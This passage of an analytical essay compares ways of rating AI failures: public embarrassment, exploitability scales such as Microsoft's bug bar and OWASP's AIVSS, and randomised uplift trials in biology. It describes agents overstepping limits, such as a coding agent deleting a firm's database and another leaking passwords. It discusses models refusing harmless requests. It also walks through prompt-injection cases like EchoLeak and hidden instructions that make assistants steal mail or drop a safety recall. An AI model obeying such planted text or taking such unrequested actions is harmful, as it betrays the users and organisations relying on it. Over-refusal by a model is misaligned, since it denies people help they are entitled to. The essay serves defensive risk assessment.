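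If that account is right, the offensive posts came from a more general fault, which was that text written by strangers could steer Grok's output. Prompt injection depends on the same weakness, and Tay had a similar fault nine years earlier. If the posts Grok was reading had contained bad investment tips, it might have passed those on instead, and fewer people would have noticed. Grok's posts were hateful, and Jewish users had good reason to be alarmed by them, but a rater who looked only at the words would have missed the underlying fault, which could cause other kinds of failure.

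The lack of an embarrassing answer is much weaker evidence. In the example, a week without a public slur lowers the chance that the filter is broken from 10% to about 4.5%. But that applies only to faults that produce slurs, and a separate biology classifier could fail completely in the same week without anyone posting a screenshot.

### People whom an uplift test can miss

Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the tools' place inside X mattered because a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, turn it into a sexualised image and circulate it on the same network.

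The victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, said it had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation*). Vergnolle cites an estimate of 23,000 or more child abuse images by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

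In this case, the embarrassment reflected serious harm. A hasty uplift test could have scored the failure low, because photo-editing software and "nudifier" apps could already produce such images. A careful test would have scored it higher, because putting the tool next to the photo brings in people who would never have searched for a nudifier app, and the uplift formula counts everything they do. Kapoor and colleagues had also identified this kind of imagery as a considerable added risk of open models in 2024. The case is therefore stronger evidence against raters who stop at "other tools can do it" than against the formula.

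The formula misses harms that nobody intends. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a teacher, and the chatbot invents a conviction for assault. The teacher may lose their job, but the parent wasn't trying to harm anyone, so the model hasn't raised anyone's chance of success. A rater can fill this gap by counting harm to users and bystanders directly. This is better than using embarrassment as a proxy, because the teacher's loss is the same even if the story never reaches a newspaper.

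Embarrassment is also a poor substitute for the harm because a fix can reduce the number of images reporters see by more than it reduces the number people make. After the backlash, X stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia, which is suing over the images, alleges that this "simply made that generation profitable" and that people could still make them through Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Grok had kept producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

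The company says that it promptly tightened its protections once "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. Virginia alleges that the weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and points to published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent". If Virginia is right, some of these images were not model failures in the strict sense, because the developer had not seriously tried to prevent them, but they still harmed the people in the photos.

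### Regulators and courts

Fines, lawsuits and bans often begin with a public failure, so a developer that leaves embarrassment out of its ratings may be unprepared for them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, responded unusually quickly to Grok's images. It contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself (RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives "widespread reports" about Grok as the reason. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes political pressure on the regulator to move fast.

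Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies to any company with qualifying revenue above £180 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to have the service blocked in the UK.

By its October update, Ofcom had still reached no finding against X and had narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It also cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of how the law treats chatbots (Ofcom). Legal exposure therefore depended partly on where an image was made, even though this made no difference to the person in it.

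The investigation found one fault that nobody had been complaining about. In certain conditions, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could still open age-restricted pornography on X. Ofcom noted that this had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. The scandal led to the discovery, though a routine inspection might also have found the fault.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under that law mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had announced no outcome by early December, when a new EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

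Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Both complaints rely heavily on investigative journalism, as Rankin points out, so publicity provided much of the evidence as well as pressure. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. The totals would depend on what the courts count as one violation (Popular AI), and neither case has been decided.

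Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 had milder consequences. Poland's digital minister said his country would report Grok to the European Commission. But on 14 July, less than a week after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI.

The Air Canada case began as a private refund dispute. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and asked for a partial refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

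In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, but the *Washington Post* still covered it within four days.

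Embarrassment was a poor measure of harm in this case. The chatbot's answer was polite and plausible, so a screenshot of it would have drawn little attention. The airline's defence probably attracted more coverage than the mistake did. If 1,000 passengers had lost the same amount after reading the same answer, the total loss would have been about $650,000, but newspapers would have had nothing to report until one of them sued. One customer's emails gave Air Canada all the information it needed to fix the chatbot.

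The threat of legal action is a good reason for a developer to act quickly, but including it in a severity score can count the same harm twice. A fine for harming the people in a set of images partly reflects that harm, so adding it to a score that already includes their injuries inflates the score. The threat fits better under priority, where a regulator's deadline is a good reason to repair a failure sooner. Governments can also act before anyone has established how much harm a failure does, as the US government did over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

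### How bounty programmes price brand damage

Companies that pay for reports of AI failures have to decide how much to pay for embarrassing ones. Intigriti runs bug bounties for other companies, and its *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) separates security findings from safety findings. If a prompt injection gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order, that is a security finding, and Intigriti can score it on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. If a model produces hateful language on request, that is a safety finding, and CVSS can't score it because no data has leaked and no system has broken. Barlow describes the harm as reputational and leaves Intigriti's client to decide how serious it is.

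Intigriti and the customer therefore write a severity table together, based on the customer's worst cases. Hateful language in marketing for a children's book would rate far higher than the same language on an internal company page. A bank and an entertainment app might put the same failure at opposite ends of their tables. The reward depends on how bad the outcome is, how reliably the researcher can repeat it and how many people it could reach. A crude jailbreak can therefore earn more than an ingenious one if the customer considers its output worse.

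This is a sensible way to buy reports, though Barlow has a commercial reason to recommend it, because Intigriti sells it. It is seriously limited as a measure of severity, because the table is meant to reflect what a failure would have cost the customer. The children's book publisher would pay well for a report about slurs. But if someone uses a model to turn a stranger's photo into a nude image, the harm to the stranger affects the price only to the extent that it would cost the customer something. Customers who write their own tables may also have reasons to keep the ratings low.

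### Attention, effort and refusals

The main objection to counting embarrassment is that public attention goes to vivid cases with a famous name attached. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the parliament. Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. An obscure site has no reputation to protect, so embarrassment puts no pressure on it. If the site runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer may never be named in news coverage either.

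Public attention is also easy to manufacture. A prankster who spends an evening getting a chatbot to produce slurs can embarrass the developer more than the man with the bacterium, who tells nobody. Ranking repairs by publicity would let pranksters decide which failures developers fix first.

Defenders can answer that embarrassment should decide what the developer investigates first, and that the developer should rate severity only after investigating. An engineer might need two hours to learn whether a slur came from a broken filter or from a prankster who kept trying until something got through. If the filter is broken, the rating should reflect everything it was supposed to stop, but if the filter is sound, the slur should get a low rating however many people have seen it. Defenders who give this answer still treat embarrassment as a warning, but they no longer use it to measure severity.

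Another worry is that staff will spend their time on offensive words while dangerous help gets through. Executives see the screenshots but are less likely to see a list of laboratory questions that the model answered in too much detail. Work on one problem doesn't necessarily help with the other. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* warns that a guardrail built to stop jailbreaks may completely miss prompt injections, and vice versa. Pillar sells security tools, but the warning follows from how the attacks work. A filter that looks for slurs won't catch a polite instruction to forward somebody's email.

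Defenders can reply that preventing embarrassment also makes a model harder to exploit when the developer fixes the cause of a failure rather than blocking particular words. Stopping Grok from taking its views from strangers' posts would also reduce its exposure to other hostile text. Adding "Hitler" to a list of forbidden words would leave that exposure unchanged and hinder people studying history.

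The remaining objection is that fear of screenshots makes models refuse harmless requests, like the history student's. If a developer prevents embarrassing answers about religion by having its model avoid the subject, a Muslim teenager who asks how to deal with bullying gets no help. An offensive answer may bring a week of bad press, while a person who gets a needless refusal usually closes the window and tries something else. A developer guided by embarrassment will therefore tend to make its model refuse too much.

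Excessive caution can be embarrassing too. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google admitted that its attempt to show a range of people had gone wrong, and that the model had become much more cautious than intended and was refusing some harmless requests. But the strange pictures drew far more attention than the refusals. A developer that wants to know how often its model refuses harmless requests has to measure that itself, because news coverage is unlikely to show it.

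## The case for rating failures by what attackers can do to deployed systems

A security engineer who sees the screenshot of the bank chatbot's insult will want to know what the chatbot is connected to. If it can only answer questions about overdrafts, a stranger who takes control of it can make it say more rude things, but if it can also look up accounts and move money, the stranger could empty a customer's savings. On this view, a failure is as bad as what it lets someone do to a working system and its users, and text on a screen does not yet count as harm.

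Software companies already treat ordinary flaws this way. In May, Microsoft (2026) warned customers to expect more urgent updates because flaws were being found faster, but it kept its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix. It still bases severity on "real-world impact and exploitability".

This criterion needs less guesswork than the other two. A researcher can show on a test account that a flaw exposes email, without recruiting volunteers or estimating how many people want to grow a dangerous bacterium. Raters don't have to wait for press coverage. The ratchet problem also mostly disappears, because a thief who wants one hospital's emails gains nothing from a flaw in another hospital's assistant.

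### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft (2023) introduced its severity classification for AI systems as an extension of its "bug bar", the guide its security staff already used for ordinary software. The company wanted outside researchers and its own engineers to have a common way to discuss a flaw's impact.

The current version of Microsoft's severity ratings counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if its unintended output results in "a specific security impact". Suppose a stranger's email makes an assistant write its summaries in pirate slang. The injection has worked, but a researcher who reports it has shown no security impact. If the same email makes the assistant send the stranger last month's invoices, the flaw is rated Critical, or Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft applies the same two levels to attacks that slightly alter a valid input, such as an image,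 so that the model misreads it.

In another group of vulnerabilities, attackers use a model's answers to infer information they shouldn't have. The severity level depends on how confidential the information is, and the attacker must be able to infer it with enough certainty for it to be useful.

| What the attacker can obtain | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
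| Unknown details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A reconstructed training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Microsoft rates copying a secret model as Critical and copying one that anyone can download as Low. This requires a baseline comparison like those in the uplift debate, but it is easy to make because Microsoft knows whether it has published the weights.

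Microsoft does not assign severity levels to content problems. It decides only whether they are in scope for investigation, considering the depth of the model's answer, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. One category, "Malicious Uses", covers content that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed for a harmful activity. Microsoft therefore uses something close to an uplift test to decide which content to investigate.

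### The same flaw in five products

Suppose five companies build products on a model that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents. The products are invented, and the severity levels are what Microsoft's rules would probably give.

| Product | What a hidden instruction could achieve | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser for public web pages | A misleading summary | None |
| Mail assistant with no way to send data out | A misleading summary of private mail | None |
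| Mail assistant that sends messages after the user clicks "approve" | Theft of mail from users who click | Important |
| Mail assistant that sends messages by itself | Theft of mail from any user | Critical |
| Finance agent that pays invoices by itself | Payments to the attacker | Critical |

An equally gullible model can do more harm in one deployment than in another. An assistant's access to private data is of little use to a thief unless the assistant can also send that data out. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An engineer can break the combination by removing any one of the three, which is often quicker than retraining a model.

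The table is harder to use for a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses, because the developer may not know what those businesses have connected to the model. It could publish the conditions under which each level applies, or rate the flaw for the most exposed kind of product that its customers commonly build. The second approach exaggerates the danger to the web summariser, but that is a smaller mistake than assuming every customer runs one and leaving the owner of the finance agent without a warning.

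The first two rows also show that text alone can lead to harm, so "text is not yet harm" is too strong. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes injections that need no access to other systems and only change how a model interprets information. The answer still looks reliable, so people may act on it. For example, a hidden instruction in a supplier's brochure could make an assistant leave a safety recall out of its comparison of infusion pumps, and a hospital might then buy the recalled pumps.

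An engineer can reply that the hospital's purchasing process is part of the deployed system, so a corrupted purchase is a real impact. That is fair, but the rating then depends on who reads the summary and whether they check it, which is much harder to establish than whether an email was sent outside the organization.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. An attacker could have stolen a company's data by emailing an employee, even if the employee did nothing. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

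The data at risk potentially included everything Copilot could reach: chat histories, documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Teams conversations and other company data loaded into the assistant. For a personnel manager, that might include salaries and sick notes. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence of an attack on any customer.

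Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the change in its own service, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft also said it was adding further defences. It took about four months to close a flaw that scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, so a high severity rating does not guarantee a quick repair.

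EchoLeak is the best argument for rating failures by exploitability. Nobody would have seen an offensive answer, and there were no known victims, so a developer concerned with embarrassment had little reason to fix the flaw quickly. The thief also wouldn't have learned anything about weapons or hacking from the model. The uplift formula could still give EchoLeak a high score if the rater compared the thief's chance of stealing the email with and without the flaw. But the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern what a model helps its user do, and in this case the user would have been the victim.

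A similar Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, followed a year later, in June 2026. It exposed emails, files and login codes, but the victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that an attacker could have reached whatever the signed-in user could open. The flaw's CVSS score was only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the click. Microsoft nevertheless rated it critical, although its AI classification puts thefts that need a click one level lower. The company describes the classification as guidelines, and its staff evidently did not follow it mechanically here.

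They had a good reason if they were thinking about organisations. Suppose an attacker sends the link to 20 employees, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of clicking. The attacker can expect one victim, compared with 20 for a zero-click flaw. But the chance of getting at least one victim is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Requiring a click protects most employees but does much less to protect their employer. An attacker who needs only one mailbox, perhaps to find a password-reset link, still has nearly two-thirds of the chance of success that a zero-click flaw would give.

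### Damage without an attacker

Agents can also create security holes that nobody intended. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables stored on the computer, where programs often keep passwords, and leaked ones that still worked.

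A rater can still ask what an attacker could do with leaked passwords. An attacker could do very little if the passwords ended up in a private log that three engineers can read and the company changed them the same afternoon. But if they ended up in a public code repository, anyone who found them could log in.

Asking what attackers can do doesn't help rate a failure in which an agent destroys something on its own. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, it gave no outsider a way in, but that didn't help the car rental firms' customers. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, and its count can't show how common such damage is without the number of agents in use. But there are enough cases that a severity scale for agents should cover them.

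The obvious fix is to rate a failure by what it does to the system, regardless of who or what triggers it. An attacker then matters mainly because they can make the failure more likely. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million may never affect an honest user, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can make it happen every time.

### What OWASP adds to CVSS

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used guides to software security, has tried to turn the effect of tools, memory and autonomy into a number. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, presented the current version of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March. A rater first scores the technical flaw with version 4.0 of CVSS. AIVSS then adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

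AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

To calculate F, the rater scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The factors are the agent's freedom to act without human approval, the power of its tools, control through ordinary language, use of information about its surroundings, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, work with other agents and the ability to modify itself.

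T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

OWASP gives the example of an attacker who gradually steers a long-running assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw scores only 2.1 on CVSS. The assistant's factors add up to 6.5, the attack has a demonstration and there are no effective protections, so the AIVSS score is:

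2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1

That moves the flaw from Low to High. When most of a score comes from the added part, as it does here, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent rather than focus on patching the flaw. If the company removed the assistant's memory between sessions and its ability to change its own goals, F would fall to 5 and the score to 5.9, which is Medium. The advice suits prompt injection particularly well, because closing one route often leaves others open. For example, researchers found SearchLeak a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

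The small difference between 0.97 and 1 reflects OWASP's belief that attackers can use a demonstrated flaw almost at once. Many attacks on agents consist of ordinary sentences, and attackers can use AI agents to turn a published description into a working attack. Early evidence from Spain supports this belief. Townsend (2026) reports in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that the country's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data.

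One weakness of the formula is that all ten factors carry the same weight, so an agent's use of ordinary language can add as much to its score as unrestricted control of a company's cloud servers. An engineer who thinks text is not yet harm should find it odd that the assistant in the example above is rated High, since it scores zero for tools and does nothing worse than give inaccurate answers.

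AIVSS scores also bunch together at the top. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates one Low, three Medium, three High and three Critical, while AIVSS rates three High and seven Critical. Some bunching is expected because OWASP considers these risks especially important and the examples assume no effective protections. But a team with seven Critical findings out of ten still doesn't know which to fix first.

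Strong protections, by contrast, multiply the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw behind them can score above 6.7 or be rated High. The result can fall below the original CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as the floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work. It also warns raters against averaging scores or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4.

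For now, the ten factors are more useful as a checklist than as a sum. They remind raters to ask about memory or borrowed identities, which someone used to scoring ordinary software might forget. They also exclude the developer's public image, whereas an earlier draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, scored reputational damage.

### Dangerous advice that breaches nothing

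The main objection to this criterion is that it can miss dangerous failures such as the jailbreak by the man with the bacterium, which breaches nobody's system. That failure scores 0 under CVSS, however many people the bacterium could kill, unless the rater counts the defeated safeguard itself as damage to the system.

AIVSS doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot he used has agent factors that add up to 3, and somebody has demonstrated the jailbreak. Starting from a CVSS score of 0, the formula gives 10 × 0.3 × 0.97, or 2.9. If the same chatbot calls a customer an idiot, that failure also scores 2.9, because the formula doesn't include the content of the answer.

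The human safety measure in version 4.0 of CVSS doesn't fill this gap. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that it covers predictable injuries from the exploitation of a technical vulnerability. It would cover an attacker changing the dose on a hospital's infusion pump, but not the laboratory advice, because the chatbot keeps working normally and any injury depends on what the man does afterwards.

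Defenders can accept all this and reply that dangerous advice needs a separate scale. An engineer can check whether an email reached a stranger, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a laboratory tip would get someone past a real obstacle. Intigriti separates security findings from safety findings in a similar way.

The reply is convincing as long as the second scale exists. Under Microsoft's classification, a slur and a weapons recipe that isn't publicly available can both be in scope, but neither gets a severity level. A manager who sorts the company's open reports by severity would find a mail theft rated Critical at the top and the recipe among the unrated items, next to the slur. If the second scale has its own levels, the recipe will come before the slur, but the manager still can't tell whether the recipe should come before the mail theft.

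Helping someone hack can count as a failure on both scales, added capability and exploitability. Suppose someone jailbreaks a coding agent and has it break into a stranger's server. The developer's own systems are intact and none of its other customers has lost anything, so a rater who looks only at the developer's product finds no breach. But the server's owner has suffered the kind of damage that security engineers measure, and the attacker might not have managed the break-in without the model.

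## What trials of added capability have found

Researchers have tried to measure added capability by giving AI models to some volunteers and withholding them from others. They have found no clear effect on novices in a biology laboratory, but large effects on hacking and on biology questions answered at a computer. These results can rule out some severity ratings, but none shows how much capability a particular jailbreak adds.

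### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use only the web, and the other can use the web and AI models. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the models. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the AI group and do better because they tried harder.

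Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a harmless task that calls for some of the same skills. The scorers should be blinded, meaning they don't know which group produced each result, because a scorer who expects AI to help may mark the AI group's work generously. The volunteers always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect their confidence and effort.

The web-only group is the baseline, so a jailbreak adds less than such a trial reports if attackers already have an open-weight model.

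### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks. An independent statistician assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the web-only group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the web-only group. Nobody in either group could ask another person for technical help.

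Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols. The five tasks used low-risk materials to simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them before the assessors saw them.

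Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the web-only group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks.

| Task | Web and AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
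| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the cell culture gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P value fell to 0.025. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, possibly for reasons connected with their group. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the increased chance of a false positive.

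The AI group did get further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than not, but the trial didn't establish one.

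### How large an effect the result leaves open

A confidence interval shows which true differences would fit the data reasonably well. For the main measure, the usual approximation gives:

difference = 5.19% − 6.58% = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.0519 × 0.9481 ÷ 77 + 0.0658 × 0.9342 ÷ 76) = 3.8 points

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error = about −8.8 to +6.1 points

The approximation is rough when only nine people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with AI doubling novices' completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, and also with AI lowering it considerably.

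The trial was too small given how few participants finished. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the web-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual web-only rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% in the AI group.

It can still rule out the very large effects that many people expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points, which is well outside either interval. The virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

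The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. After they learned the result, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to finish, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an outbreak, so a rater shouldn't multiply the risk of an attack by the ratio found in a trial.

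Small effects on rare events are much harder to measure. In the invented laboratory case, the model's advice raised each person's chance of releasing a bacterium from 0.1% to 0.6%. A trial would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total and cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

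### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and coding problems. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

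On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

This study's design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between the two conditions instead of being assigned one at random. The other 47 usually did one coding task each. A few participants also found some of the published questions online. But the gap was so large that these flaws probably don't account for most of it.

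AI access did not improve scores on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise on which the web-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. The exercise also had other problems: some models refused to help, and the instructions were missing a section. If their explanation is right, though, a jailbreak adds less for someone who already has the right document.

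Earlier, smaller studies had found little evidence of added capability. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which employees without laboratory experience attempted a bench task, but with about ten participants it was too small to show more than how such a trial might work. In early 2024 the research organisation RAND compared attack plans by teams with and without AI and found no statistically significant difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the P value as 0.64. At about the same time, OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biology experts and 50 students and found small gains from GPT-4 that were not statistically significant.

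### Why success on a screen may not carry over to the bench

Exam candidates are told what the problem is, but someone whose cell culture is dying has to notice it, guess which of many things went wrong and describe it well enough for a model to help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lacked the knowledge to ask useful follow-up questions or recognise a bad answer. Some of the work also depends on manual skill and visual judgement, which are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

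Bench work is also sequential, so one failed step spoils the result. If success on each of the three core tasks had been independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1.2% of the web-only group would have finished all three, given the rates in the table. The actual rates were several times higher because the same few able people tended to succeed at every task. So few people finished that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the web-only group.

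The difference between computer work and lab work doesn't explain everything. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at a planning step in molecular cloning that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right because they had requested the correct materials, among others. But only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempts.

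Twelve people in the AI group completed the cloning task. They were 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the hands-on part may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task. The actual figure was 16%, compared with 18% in the web-only group. The 32% is a generous estimate, since people who plan well are probably also better at lab work, but wrong advice could still have hidden a large part of the uplift from a more accurate model.

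### Trials by developers

Amazon has run the largest planning trial. Gupta and colleagues, most of them then at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used web search, another used an unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

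Amazon counted uplift as material only if people planning from scratch did better with the model than without it, and people revising an existing plan with the model also improved it. Each gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filter, and a retest found no material uplift.

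Requiring both comparisons was wise because the revision comparison is weak by itself. The web-only group didn't return for a second day, so the trial can't separate the model's effect on a revised plan from the effect of another day's work. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect specialists' predictions.

The trial also showed that good answers do not always produce uplift. Specialists judged the model's instruction to be at least expert level in 69% of the chemistry cases they rated and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

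Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's tests, includes two uplift trials. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that card, reports that people using the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so some of the difference between models may be noise. In the other trial, which used a catastrophic scenario, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

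Some developers' newest tests don't involve human users. The biology evaluations that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* test the model alone, for example on how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out. These tests have no comparison group, so they measure what the model can do but not how much it adds to what people can do without it.

### Hacking

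Computer-based trials test hacking much more directly than biological attacks, because hacking is done on a computer while a biological attack also requires laboratory work. However, a test network may have weaker defences than a real one.

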